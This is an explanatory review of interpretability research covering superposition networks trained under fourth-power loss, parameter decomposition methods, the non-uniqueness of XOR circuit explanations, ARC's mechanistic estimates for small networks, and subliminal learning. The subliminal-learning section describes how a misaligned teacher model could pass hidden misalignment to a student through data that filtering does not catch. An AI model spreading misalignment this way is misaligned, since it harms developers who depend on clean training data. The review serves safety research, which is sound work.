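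The toy model of superposition avoids the tie because the ReLU on its outputs removes negative interference. In the 50-neuron network, the ReLUs come earlier, so the interference stays in the outputs.

Raising the errors to the fourth power breaks the tie, because one large error then adds much more to the loss than several small ones. The blog version of *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* credits Lucius Bushnaq, a co-author of the original paper, with suggesting a loss of this kind in a comment on the criticism. He reasoned that a network computing in superposition does many things at low precision, whereas squared error on continuous values rewards getting a few exactly right.

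### The repaired network and its code

*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removes the residual path and trains the network to output ReLU(x). Its main version also drops the embedding, which leaves a 100-50-100 network with 10,000 weights and no biases. Adding the embedding back gives practically the same solution.

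The network learned only half of the 100 functions when trained with squared error, but learned all of them about equally well when trained with the fourth power of the error. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how evenly the error was spread by dividing its standard deviation across features by its mean. This ratio is close to 1 if half of the features have no error and the other half have equal error, and 0 if all features have the same error. It was 0.999 for squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, so the other exponents above 2 worked about as well as 4.

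The weights from the inputs to the neurons fall into two groups, one around 0.34 and the other around −0.02. The large weights connect each feature to 5, 6 or 7 neurons, which form its codeword, and each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. There are more than two million ways to choose 5 neurons out of 50, so 100 features can easily have different codewords with little overlap.

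If one feature is active with strength 0.5, its codeword neurons each receive about 0.17. The other neurons receive about −0.01, which the ReLU turns into zero. The output weights then decode the feature from the set of active neurons. If the input is −0.5 instead, the codeword neurons receive negative sums and stay at zero, so the output is close to zero, as it should be.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the set of neurons identifies the feature. They took the activations produced by one feature and placed them on the codeword neurons of another feature with an equally long codeword. In every pair they tried, the second feature's output was then the largest.

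They also rebuilt the network from its codewords and three numbers: one value for all the large input weights, one for all the small ones, and a scale for the output weights. The output weights are this scale times the pseudoinverse of the input weight matrix, which is the matrix that comes closest to inverting it.

| Network | Fourth-power loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained codewords, individual input weights, pseudoinverse output | 1.05 |
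| Trained codewords, two input values, trained output weights | 1.06 |
| Best designed codewords, three numbers | 1.12 |
| Trained codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Random codewords with 5 neurons each, three numbers | 1.90 |
| Half of the features exact, a constant added for the rest | about 26 |
| Half of the features exact, the rest ignored | about 28 |
| Random network | about 56 |

Besides the three numbers, a full description needs a list of which neurons belong to each codeword. But the particular list seems to matter little. Codewords designed to have equal lengths, an equal load on every neuron and small overlaps work as well as the trained ones.

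The remaining gap of 13 per cent is only partly understood. The large input weights are not all equal, and making them equal raises the loss. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about two-thirds of the variation. But when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim designed a code in which every neuron belonged to the same number of codewords, the best-fitting weights still varied almost as much. The trained output weights also differ slightly from the pseudoinverse, and nobody has worked out why.

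This network computes the 100 functions only approximately. An active feature comes out at about 81 per cent of its correct value, because shrinking the outputs also shrinks the leaks into the outputs of inactive features. On inputs with one active feature, it still can't have a lower total squared error than the naive solution, since no network of this design can. The repaired network's advantage is that it replaces a few large errors with many small ones. Whether this helps in a larger network depends on how well later layers tolerate small errors, as it did for the loss that counted only active features.

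### Other tasks and sizes

The form of the code depends on the task. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons to compute the AND of all 4,950 pairs of 100 yes-or-no inputs, with three inputs active at a time. Every neuron contributed to every output, whereas in the design by Hänni and co-authors, each neuron connects to only a few inputs.

In Newgas's network, each neuron's input weights take one of two values, such as 0.1 and −0.25, in no apparent pattern. For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four groups: those with the high weight on both inputs, those with the low weight on both, and two groups with one of each. If every neuron also has a bias of 0.05 and both inputs are active, a neuron in the first group outputs 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.25, and neurons in the other three groups output zero. Adding the averages of the first two groups, subtracting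 those of the mixed groups and multiplying by 4 gives 1. The same calculation gives 0 if only one input is active or neither is. Other active inputs add noise, which averages out over many neurons. With ten or more inputs active, training began to produce worse solutions.

Newgas used a form of squared error but reweighted the examples so that the rare ones with active inputs counted as much as the common ones with none. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's result therefore doesn't mean that squared error prevents shared computation in every task. *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters*, a 2026 post about a small network that must report which of its inputs are active, found sparse codewords much like theirs.

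Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried a network ten times as large, with 1,000 features, 500 neurons and an embedding of only 500 dimensions. Its errors were again spread almost evenly, with a variation of 0.06. They did not check whether this network used the same kind of code, and nobody has yet shown that the code appears in networks with several layers.

### Weight decomposition and the missing answer

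Until the repair, researchers were testing decomposition methods on a network whose correct decomposition they didn't know. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) applied SPD, a successor of APD, to the original 50-neuron network. SPD splits each weight matrix into pieces that each read from and write to a single direction. Small helper networks predict how much of each piece can be removed for a given input, and SPD checks these predictions during training by removing random amounts of the pieces.

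Both methods split the input weights into 100 components, one per input. For the output weights, APD again found about 100 components, while SPD found 50 pieces that were all active together and so effectively formed a single component. Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure which answer was right. They concluded that APD's was wrong, because SPD's fitted the original computation more closely and APD had used a poor setting for the number of active components. This argument is reasonable, but it judges the methods by how well their answers fit, whereas a testbed is meant to provide an independent answer. Neither decomposition showed that the network's advantage came from the mixing.

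Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use the repaired network as the known answer for such tests. It is a better reference than the original because they worked out its code without any decomposition method, but their account of its weights is still incomplete.

The methods have meanwhile moved on to language models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) introduces a further version, VPD, which searches for the combinations of pieces whose removal does the most damage, instead of removing pieces only at random as SPD did. It decomposes a whole small language model, including the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text. The paper's announcement in May 2026, two months before the repaired testbed was published, called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale".

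## Networks small enough to check every explanation

Researchers who tested decomposition methods on the 50-neuron network had no correct answer to compare the results with. In a network with a few dozen parameters, researchers can list and check every candidate explanation. A group in Grenoble did this for a network with 25 parameters and found that tens of thousands of explanations passed the usual tests. ARC set a stricter test, which neither ARC nor the outsiders who tried have passed for a network with 432 parameters.

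### What an explanation has to provide

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-3-3-1 network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They asked whether the standards of mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation of how the network does this. The network has only 18 connections, so a computer can try all 262,144 subsets of them.

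Here, an explanation is an algorithm together with the place in the network where it runs. The algorithms are combinations of logic gates, such as (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B), which is one way to compute XOR. Researchers can look for the place first, or start with an algorithm and look for where it runs.

Researchers who start by locating the computation search for a circuit, a part of the network that connects inputs to outputs. They delete everything else and run the circuit alone. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the whole network's. They then try to interpret each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate by dividing its activations into two ranges, one for 0 and one for 1. The interpretation is consistent if every gate, applied to the values of the neurons before it, gives the value assigned to its own neuron.

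Researchers who start from an algorithm search for neurons that correspond to its intermediate steps. The neurons and the steps are causally aligned if changing a step has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. In the formula above, for example, the step A OR B is 0 for the inputs (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 0). The formula outputs 0 for (0, 0), but setting the step to 1 changes the output to 1. So if a neuron represents A OR B, copying its activation from a run on (1, 0) into a run on (0, 0) should also change the network's output to 1. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs for which the formula and the network give the same output after such a swap. XOR has four possible inputs and so 16 ordered pairs, counting each input paired with itself. An IIA of 1 means that the formula and the network agree on all 16.

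### Tens of thousands of passing explanations

In their main example, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with zero error. These had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. When they started from the algorithm instead, they tested only two formulas, and both had perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). There were 159 ways to match the steps of these formulas to neurons. By these standards, neither the algorithm nor its location is unique.

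A fuller search of a second network of the same size found 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 readings. Tests also covered all 56 formulas for XOR that fit within the network's depth, not counting those that only reorder a gate's inputs. Four passed, with 12 locations in total.

The published details of this second network show where the large numbers come from. One neuron in the second hidden layer has three levels of activation, lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when both are 0, and highest when exactly one is 1. If the line between 0 and 1 is drawn below the middle level, the neuron computes "not both", but if it is drawn above that level, the neuron already computes XOR and the output neuron can copy the result. These readings differ in substance because they have the network finishing the task in different layers.

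Other readings hardly differ. In two of them, one neuron computes "the inputs are equal" and another computes "not both". In one reading, the output is NOT the first neuron, and in the other it is the second neuron AND NOT the first. These rules disagree only when both neurons are 0, which never happens. The second neuron is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and then the inputs are equal, so the first neuron is 1.

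The four passing formulas also overlap. Two of them, (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B) and NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B)), are the same rule with some values negated. The search matched both to the same neurons, and they differ only in which end of a neuron's range counts as 1. The other two formulas form another such pair, in which the step A OR B occurs twice. Counting each pair once leaves two algorithms and six locations. The explanation is still not unique, but the explanations conflict less than the totals suggest.

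### Larger networks, different training and handwritten digits

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search with other seeds, other logic gates and hidden layers of two to five neurons. They skipped circuits that kept 70 per cent or more of the network, so the true numbers of readings are higher than the table shows.

| Change | Readings of circuits | Locations of algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers of 5 neurons instead of 2 | Median rises from 38 to 910,000 | Median rises from 8 to 3,700 |
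| Noise added to the training inputs | Mean rises from 107,000 to 285,000 | No significant change |
| Network learns up to 4 gates at once instead of 1 | Fewer | Fewer |
| Training continues to a lower loss | Little change once the loss is below 0.1 | Slightly fewer algorithms at very low loss |

No network had only one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had only one location for an algorithm. Noise cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29, but each circuit then had about seven times as many interpretations. Even some networks with random weights that happened to compute a logic gate had several perfect explanations. An explanation that passes these tests therefore doesn't show that the network learned the algorithm during training.

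Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network, with layer sizes 784-128-128-3-3-3-1, to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its parameters, about 117,000 in total, were too many for a full search, so they searched only the last part, 3-3-3-1, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Each can be joined to the complete first part, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits. However, the part they searched has only 28 parameters, and all information about the image must pass through three neurons to reach it. The result shows that a network trained on real images can also have many valid circuits, but it is weak evidence about networks with wide layers throughout.

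### Several explanations or stricter tests

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations can serve equally well if they only have to help people predict and control the network. Physicists similarly accept both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

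Researchers who want a single explanation would need stricter tests. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation in these experiments, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different algorithm. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify whatever it leaves out. They also suggest requiring it to pass several different kinds of test. They did not try either proposal on the XOR networks, so it is unclear how many explanations would pass.

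*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two reasons why several explanations can fit the same network. The observations may be too weak to decide between explanations, in which case researchers can restrict which explanations they allow. Or the network may contain several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour, in which case researchers need more targeted interventions to tell them apart. An intervention could settle the XOR case in which two readings disagreed only when both neurons were 0, since an experimenter can set both neurons to 0 and observe the output. But if a network has two mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour, a test that singled out one of them would give a wrong answer, because the correct explanation has to include both.

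The choice between explanations may also matter in practice, such as when someone files one with a regulator. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines this case, building on the result of Méloux and colleagues. It varies seven defensible choices in the analysis and finds that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable, so the regulator's evidence would depend partly on the analyst's choices.

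### The same question in language models

Language models have too many circuits to list, but a small group of neurons has few enough subsets to test them all. The company Goodfire showed that removing 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) later investigated how many neurons such a change requires in three models with one to two billion parameters.

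Each question had two steps, such as identifying the country where the Eiffel Tower stands and then naming its capital. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer, such as France, above the final one. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

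Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that flipped the answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip it. This happened more often when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower (13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. The counts are based on comparing two logits, and Yavuz did not check what text the models produced with the separate subsets.

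These results show that an explanation naming a group of neurons need not be unique in a language model either. They cover only subsets of 12 preselected neurons, so other explanations could exist elsewhere in the model, even for the questions where no separate subsets turned up.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of neurons can pass the usual checks without explaining much. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced a smaller model's preference for the correct capital city by 27 per cent, while setting random neurons to zero had no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model depended on, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about the particular question.

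### Explanations as estimates

ARC judges explanations by a different standard. Its *AlgZoo* collection, released in January 2026, contains transformers and recurrent networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. A recurrent network reads its inputs one at a time, using the same weights at each step to combine the new input with its hidden activations from the previous step.

ARC treats an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate of its performance, which means an estimate deduced from the network's structure rather than from running the network on random inputs and counting the successes. The simplest mechanistic estimate for a network that chooses between ten options is an accuracy of 10 per cent. This is a poor estimate for a trained network because it doesn't use the weights.

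ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference with a network that takes n yes-or-no inputs. Suppose nothing known about its structure suggests an average output above 0, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs someone tries. Sampling estimates that the average over all inputs is 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, because no known feature of the structure connects the 100 tested inputs with the rest. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects there to be a structural reason, but the mechanistic estimate can use that reason only after someone has found it.

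One of ARC's two ways to score an estimate is to compare its accuracy with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

The other is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much of a network's behaviour remains a coincidence:

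total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the facts that the explanation assumes without giving a reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once the explanation is known. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* applies the formula to a circuit of logic gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of its eight inputs. With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is one bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

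| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three times in four | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation shows that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, so their OR is always TRUE. ARC built the circuit this way from a random first half, so 23 bits is the best possible total unless the random choices happened to contain another pattern.

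### The network with 10 parameters

The AlgZoo networks that ARC has studied most find the position of the second-largest number in a list. A network with d hidden neurons and a list of n numbers has d weights from the input to the hidden neurons, d² weights from the hidden neurons to one another and themselves, and nd weights from the hidden neurons to the output. With two hidden neurons and a list of two numbers, the network has 10 parameters.

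ARC's analysis of this network led to a version with weights set by hand that is always right. Call the two numbers x₀ and x₁. After the first step, one neuron holds x₀ if it is positive and the other holds −x₀ if it is negative. After the second step, the neurons hold

ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

The first logit is the first neuron minus the second, and the second logit is the reverse. For the numbers 3 and 5, the neurons output 2 and 0, so the logits are 2 and −2. The first logit is larger, so the network correctly picks the first number as the smaller one.

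The trained network works in much the same way but doesn't balance the two numbers perfectly. It can make mistakes in two of its six regions, where the weights on x₀ and x₁ agree only to about 1 part in 2¹¹ (2,048). As a result, it is wrong for about 1/(2π × 2,048) of all directions in the plane, or roughly 1 in 13,000. Measuring an error rate this low by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

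The explanation costs about 40 bits:

- ARC checked the signs of all 10 parameters and whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons was larger or smaller than 1 in size, for 14 bits.
- In each of the four regions without errors, it checked which number counted for more, for 4 bits.
- In the other two regions, it checked that the weights agreed to 1 part in 2¹¹, for 11 bits each.

Almost no surprise remains after this, because the calculation is nearly exact. ARC regards a network as fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network. ARC doesn't have an exact figure for this network, but it considers 40 bits plausible because making the weights in the last two regions nearly equal probably took some optimisation. Judging whether the network is fully understood is therefore partly subjective, even with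 only 10 parameters.

### From 32 to 432 parameters

The network with four hidden neurons and three input numbers has 32 parameters and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. Even at this size, checking every region separately would take too many bits. ARC found approximate symmetries in the weights that let one check replace several. The resulting estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC believes it more or less fully understands the network, though with less confidence than for the smaller one. ARC also built an improved version by hand that is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

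The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, takes ten numbers as input and answers correctly 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC looked for features in its hidden activations and found two neurons that together track the largest number so far, as long as that number is positive. At each step, one neuron's value becomes the sum of the pair's previous values, which is the old maximum. The other's becomes the amount by which the new number exceeds that maximum, or zero if it doesn't. For the inputs 3, 1 and 5, the pair's values are (0, 3), (3, 0) and (3, 2), and their sums, 3, 3 and 5, are the running maximum.

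Three more neurons use this pair. One holds the maximum minus the latest number. The other two hold nearly the same quantity, but one leaves the second-latest number out of the maximum and the other leaves out the third-latest. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the maximum drops to the second-largest. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network with 22 hidden neurons. It computes such a maximum for each of the ten positions and is right 99 per cent of the time.

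But ARC could not show that the whole trained network works like this. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the hand-built version. Its account of the five neurons is also approximate, and the errors grow as the features become more complex. ARC therefore has a partial description of the network but no good mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy.

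Sampling is hard to beat at this size. If a network is right with probability p, an estimate of p from N random inputs has a mean squared error of p(1 − p)/N. With 10,000 inputs, the typical error for this network is about 0.2 percentage points, and each run takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications. ARC has challenged others to match sampling and says it would consider success a major research breakthrough. To rule out lucky guesses, ARC proposes testing a method on many copies of the network with noise added to the weights.

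### Two outside attempts

Two people took up the problem in the comments on ARC's post. The first examined four neurons and used the largest and second-largest numbers so far, and how long ago the largest one arrived, in a formula to approximate the signals those neurons pass on. The formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation overall and about 95 per cent in some subsets of the data. The commenter called the account far from complete, since it left out most of the neurons and did not explain how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

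Martin Keane analysed the whole network. When he set every input except the two largest to zero, accuracy rose to 100 per cent, so the mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy. According to Keane, the hidden activations move along a spiral as the network reads more inputs, and the output weights convert the angle on the spiral into a position in the list. A correction about a quarter as large separates cases where the largest number came first from cases where the second-largest did.

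Another commenter asked Keane to turn this description into an estimate of the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then found that, for a given pair of positions, the set of active ReLUs at each step is fairly predictable. Once these are fixed, every later step is linear, so the steps can be combined into a single matrix and analysed with standard methods. This made the network's computation easier to study, but neither commenter posted an accuracy estimate that matched sampling.

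### What each standard requires of larger networks

An explanation passes or fails the XOR tests regardless of the arbitrary choices in it, such as where to draw the line between 0 and 1. Surprise accounting adds bits for each such choice, so it could rank many of the explanations that tie at a perfect score. It would not guarantee a single best explanation, but ARC doesn't need one because it wants a good estimate rather than the one true algorithm.

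ARC doesn't require people to understand the explanation either. In *Competing with sampling*, it imagines explanations as large as the network and just as unreadable, which another algorithm would use to calculate the estimate. The purpose is to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic when this is too rare to show up in tests. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the probability of 10⁻¹⁸ from about three million samples by measuring each condition separately. Without that knowledge, they would need about 10¹⁸ samples.

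*Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability* uses a different standard for a complete explanation. It reports complete mechanistic interpretations of several small trained networks that compute logical expressions. These interpretations are read from the signs of the weights, without looking at any activations, and show which neurons take part in computing each expression. ARC would also want to deduce from the weights how often the network is right, including the effect of every small irregularity.

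Neither standard is easy to apply to a network too large to search exhaustively. Finding a second explanation shows that the first is not unique, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the first is unique. A mechanistic estimate of accuracy is easier to check, because researchers can compare it with the measured accuracy of any network they can run. They can't do this for very rare events, where an estimate would be most useful. A formal proof would remove the need for such a check, but ARC considers proofs unworkable for large networks, because a proof has to allow for the worst possible interaction between all the parts, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. ARC's estimates instead assume that parts are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, so they can be wrong.

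ARC sees fully understanding the AlgZoo models as practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, but it has made more progress on networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method that estimates the average output of such a network without running it. *Competing with sampling* sketches the approach, which carries averages, variances and higher-order correlations from layer to layer. For wide networks, its estimates are more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in practice.

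The method breaks down as the number of layers grows, and ARC has opened a contest with AIcrowd to improve on it. AIcrowd describes the same task for trained networks as "remarkably hard". The 432-parameter network is trained, has only 16 hidden neurons, and applies the same weights ten times in a row. ARC expects this reuse of weights to make even random recurrent networks much harder than random fully connected ones.

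## A digit classifier that learns from another network's outputs on noise

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a neural network can acquire a skill or preference from another network's outputs, even when those outputs seem unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning and demonstrated it in language models and a small digit classifier. The classifier is about 600 times as large as the 432-parameter network whose accuracy ARC could not deduce from its weights, but a few lines of algebra predict at least the direction of the effect.

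In the main language-model experiment, a model instructed to love owls, called the teacher, continues lists of random numbers. The experimenters discard every answer that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a second copy of the same model, called the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls much more often than before fine-tuning. The effect matters for safety because developers often train models on text from other models. A misaligned teacher might pass on its misalignment through data that contain no visible sign of it, and filtering the data would not help.

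### Copying three spare outputs

The digit version uses the 784-256-256-13 network, with about 270,000 parameters. Teacher and student start from identical random weights. The teacher learns to classify MNIST digits with its ten digit logits, and the three spare logits don't enter its loss. The student learns only to reproduce the teacher's three spare logits on images of random noise, and receives no digits or labels during training. The experimenters then test the student on real digits by reading its ten digit logits.

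Guessing would give an accuracy of 10 per cent. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the original students exceeded 50 per cent. Chayanon Kitkana and Shivam Arora repeated the experiment with 100 seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their students averaged 55 per cent, ranging from 26 to 76 per cent.

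The teacher's loss does not depend on the weights that feed the spare logits, so these weights keep their random initial values. The spare logits still change, because they are computed from hidden layers that the digit training alters. They are in effect three random measurements of the last hidden layer, and the student matches them mainly by altering its own hidden layers in a similar way. The student's digit output weights are never trained, so it classifies digits by applying its initial random weights to the output of its altered hidden layers.

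### The argument for a single step

A network with one hidden weight shows why the student's hidden layers change in the right direction. Suppose the hidden value is w times the input, with w = 0.5 in both the teacher and the student, and the spare output is −2 times the hidden value. Training on digits moves the teacher's w to 0.6. For a noise input of 0.3, the teacher's spare output is then −0.36 and the student's is −0.30. Training the student to match the teacher has to lower the student's output, which means raising w towards 0.6 because the spare output's weight is negative.

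If both spare weights were +2, the teacher would output 0.36 and the student 0.30, and the student would again raise w. But if only the student's spare weight were +2, the student would output 0.30 and be trained to match −0.36, so it would lower w, away from the teacher's value. The student's w therefore moves toward the teacher's as long as both networks have the same nonzero spare weight.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive the general version in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. Let θ₀ be the shared initial parameters, x a digit image and u a noise image. The matrix A holds the derivatives of the ten digit logits on x with respect to every parameter, and B holds the derivatives of the spare logits on u. For each digit, the vector q contains the correct answer (1 or 0) minus the network's current probability. Moving the digit logits in the direction of q lowers the teacher's loss fastest.

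The teacher takes one step of gradient descent on x, with step size η_T:

θ_T − θ₀ = η_T Aᵀq

This changes its spare logits h on the noise image by approximately

h_T − h₀ ≈ B(θ_T − θ₀)

The student takes one step, with step size η, to reduce the squared difference between its spare logits and the teacher's:

θ_S − θ₀ = η Bᵀ(h_T − h₀)

Its digit logits on x therefore change by

Δz ≈ A(θ_S − θ₀) ≈ η η_T MMᵀq, where M = ABᵀ

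The matrix MMᵀ is positive semi-definite, which means that multiplying a vector by it never turns the vector by more than 90 degrees. For q, the dot product of q with MMᵀq is |Mᵀq|², which can't be negative because it is a squared length. So to first order, copying the spare logits can't move the student's digit logits against the direction that lowers the teacher's loss. Only the hidden-layer parameters contribute to M, because only they affect both kinds of logit.

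If the teacher's single step uses the whole training set, the same argument applies to the average loss over that set, though not to each image separately. The argument gives only a direction. The squared length could be tiny or zero, and the derivation does not predict an accuracy of 55 per cent.

### Hundreds of steps

In Kitkana and Arora's experiment the teacher takes about 245 steps and the student about 295. Several assumptions then fail:

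- The slopes change as the weights change. The slopes in the student's step no longer match those in the teacher's earlier steps, so the product is no longer a matrix times its own transpose.
- Most of the teacher's steps respond to other images, and their effect on the logits for x can be harmful.
- The approximation for the change in the spare logits holds only while the teacher stays close to the student.
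- Both studies train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter separately, whereas the derivation assumes plain gradient descent.

Li and colleagues show that a positive semi-definite part remains in the formula at every step. They assume, but do not prove, that the other terms behave like random noise and cancel out over time.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, tested how far the teacher can move from the starting point it shares with the student. Their study is mainly about quantum circuits, but it includes ordinary fully connected networks with six spare logits. As they raised the teacher's learning rate, the student's accuracy first rose, because the teacher had learned more, and then fell once the teacher had moved too far from the starting point.

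At each step of the student's training, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient the student followed, which came from copying the spare logits on noise, with the gradient of the loss on real digits, which the student never used. The cosine between the two gradients was positive on 78 per cent of steps, but it averaged only 0.0075, an angle of 89.6 degrees, so they were almost perpendicular. The alignment was strongest early in training, when the student's loss on digits fell fastest.

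To find out whether such a small overlap could matter, they removed it. Whenever the copying gradient g_c had a positive overlap with the digit gradient g_d, they replaced it with

g_c − (g_c · g_d / |g_d|²) g_d

which is perpendicular to g_d. The students still matched the spare logits as well as before, but their accuracy on digits fell to 10.1 per cent. This is strong evidence that the overlap causes the learning. The test is a little lopsided, though, because Kitkana and Arora left the gradient alone on steps where it pointed against the digits. That may be part of the reason why the loss on digits ended up much higher than in the unmodified runs.

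### Which parts of the set-up are necessary

Li and colleagues ran their controls on a smaller network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU neurons, ten logits for the digits and 20 spare logits. The teacher reached 96.4 per cent accuracy.

| Condition | Student's accuracy on real digits |
|---|---|
| Same initial weights, normal copying | 75.16% |
| No copying | 8.37% |
| Different initial weights | 9.52% |
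| Hidden layer frozen | 8.37% |
| Output layers frozen | 73.11% |

The failure with different initial weights is consistent with the one-weight example. It also rules out the idea that the spare logits describe digits in a general way that any network could use.

Freezing the hidden layer had to give the same accuracy as no copying, because the digit output weights never change and the freeze fixed everything else that affects the digit logits. Freezing the output layers is more informative, because it stops the student from matching the teacher by adjusting its spare weights. Freezing them barely changed the accuracy. Li and colleagues don't report the spread over seeds. The gaps between success and failure are too large for this to matter much, but the difference between 75 and 73 per cent could easily be chance.

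Li and colleagues also varied the number of spare logits from 1 to 100. Accuracy rose steeply at first and levelled off between 5 and 10 spare logits, with the best students reaching only about 83 per cent. They describe this number as a bottleneck, since with three spare logits MMᵀ can stretch at most three independent directions. This limit applies to each noise image separately. M differs between images, so many images together can cover more directions, which helps explain how three spare logits can transfer a ten-class task.

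The choice of images also matters: uniform and Gaussian noise worked best, real MNIST digits transferred less, and digits with shuffled pixels or a single constant image did worse still or failed. Li and colleagues suggest that noise excites all parts of the hidden layer, whereas real images excite only some. This explains the constant image's result well but is less convincing for real digits, because the slopes for one digit image should overlap more with those for another digit than with those for noise. Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether the wider coverage of noise outweighs this greater overlap.

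### The fully connected network and LeNet-5

*Distributed Subliminal Learning* (Fenoglio, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) turns the effect into a method for training a shared model without exchanging data or weights. Twenty participants start from the same network, and each trains a copy on their own share of MNIST. They then send a server only their networks' outputs on noise images, and the server trains the shared network to reproduce these outputs. The cycle repeats for up to 200 rounds. Noise with independent pixels is not the best choice for every architecture.

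The study compared a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons and LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. It used three kinds of noise: independent random pixels, blurred random pixels, and Fourier noise, which is a sum of random waves in which the broad waves are stronger than the fine ones. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over three seeds.

| Noise | Fully connected, 2,048 images per participant | LeNet-5, 1,024 images per participant |
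|---|---|---|
| Independent pixels | 96.3 ± 1.2% | 75.6 ± 33.8% |
| Blurred | 95.0 ± 0.1% | 95.1 ± 0.9% |
| Fourier | 93.8 ± 0.2% | 95.0 ± 0.5% |

A standard deviation of 34 points over three seeds means that at least one LeNet-5 run performed badly with independent pixels. Using more images didn't fix this. In a variant where all participants shared one set of 8,192 images, LeNet-5 averaged 53 per cent with independent pixels and 94 per cent with blurred noise.

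These results count against Li and colleagues' explanation as a general rule, because blurring the noise removes variation but helps LeNet-5. Fenoglio and colleagues suggest that the noise has to suit the part of the network that receives it. A fully connected layer can respond to every pixel separately, while a convolutional filter responds to patterns across neighbouring pixels. With a larger convolutional network for CIFAR-10, they found that the teachers predicted a narrower range of classes on noise with independent pixels than on blurred noise.

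The participants send their digit logits along with three spare ones, so the comparison does not directly replicate the original experiment. It shows which noise extracts the most from each architecture, but not whether LeNet-5 could learn digits from spare logits alone.

Zhang and Chen found a larger difference between architectures when they removed the spare logits and the noise. They trained networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images in the same format, with ten logits for each dataset. They then trained the teacher further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student started from the network as it was before the swap and was trained to match only the teacher's digit logits, using real digits. A fully connected student with four hidden neurons confused trousers and sandals about 41 per cent as often as its teacher. Wider networks learned less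 of this confusion, and two small convolutional networks learned almost none.

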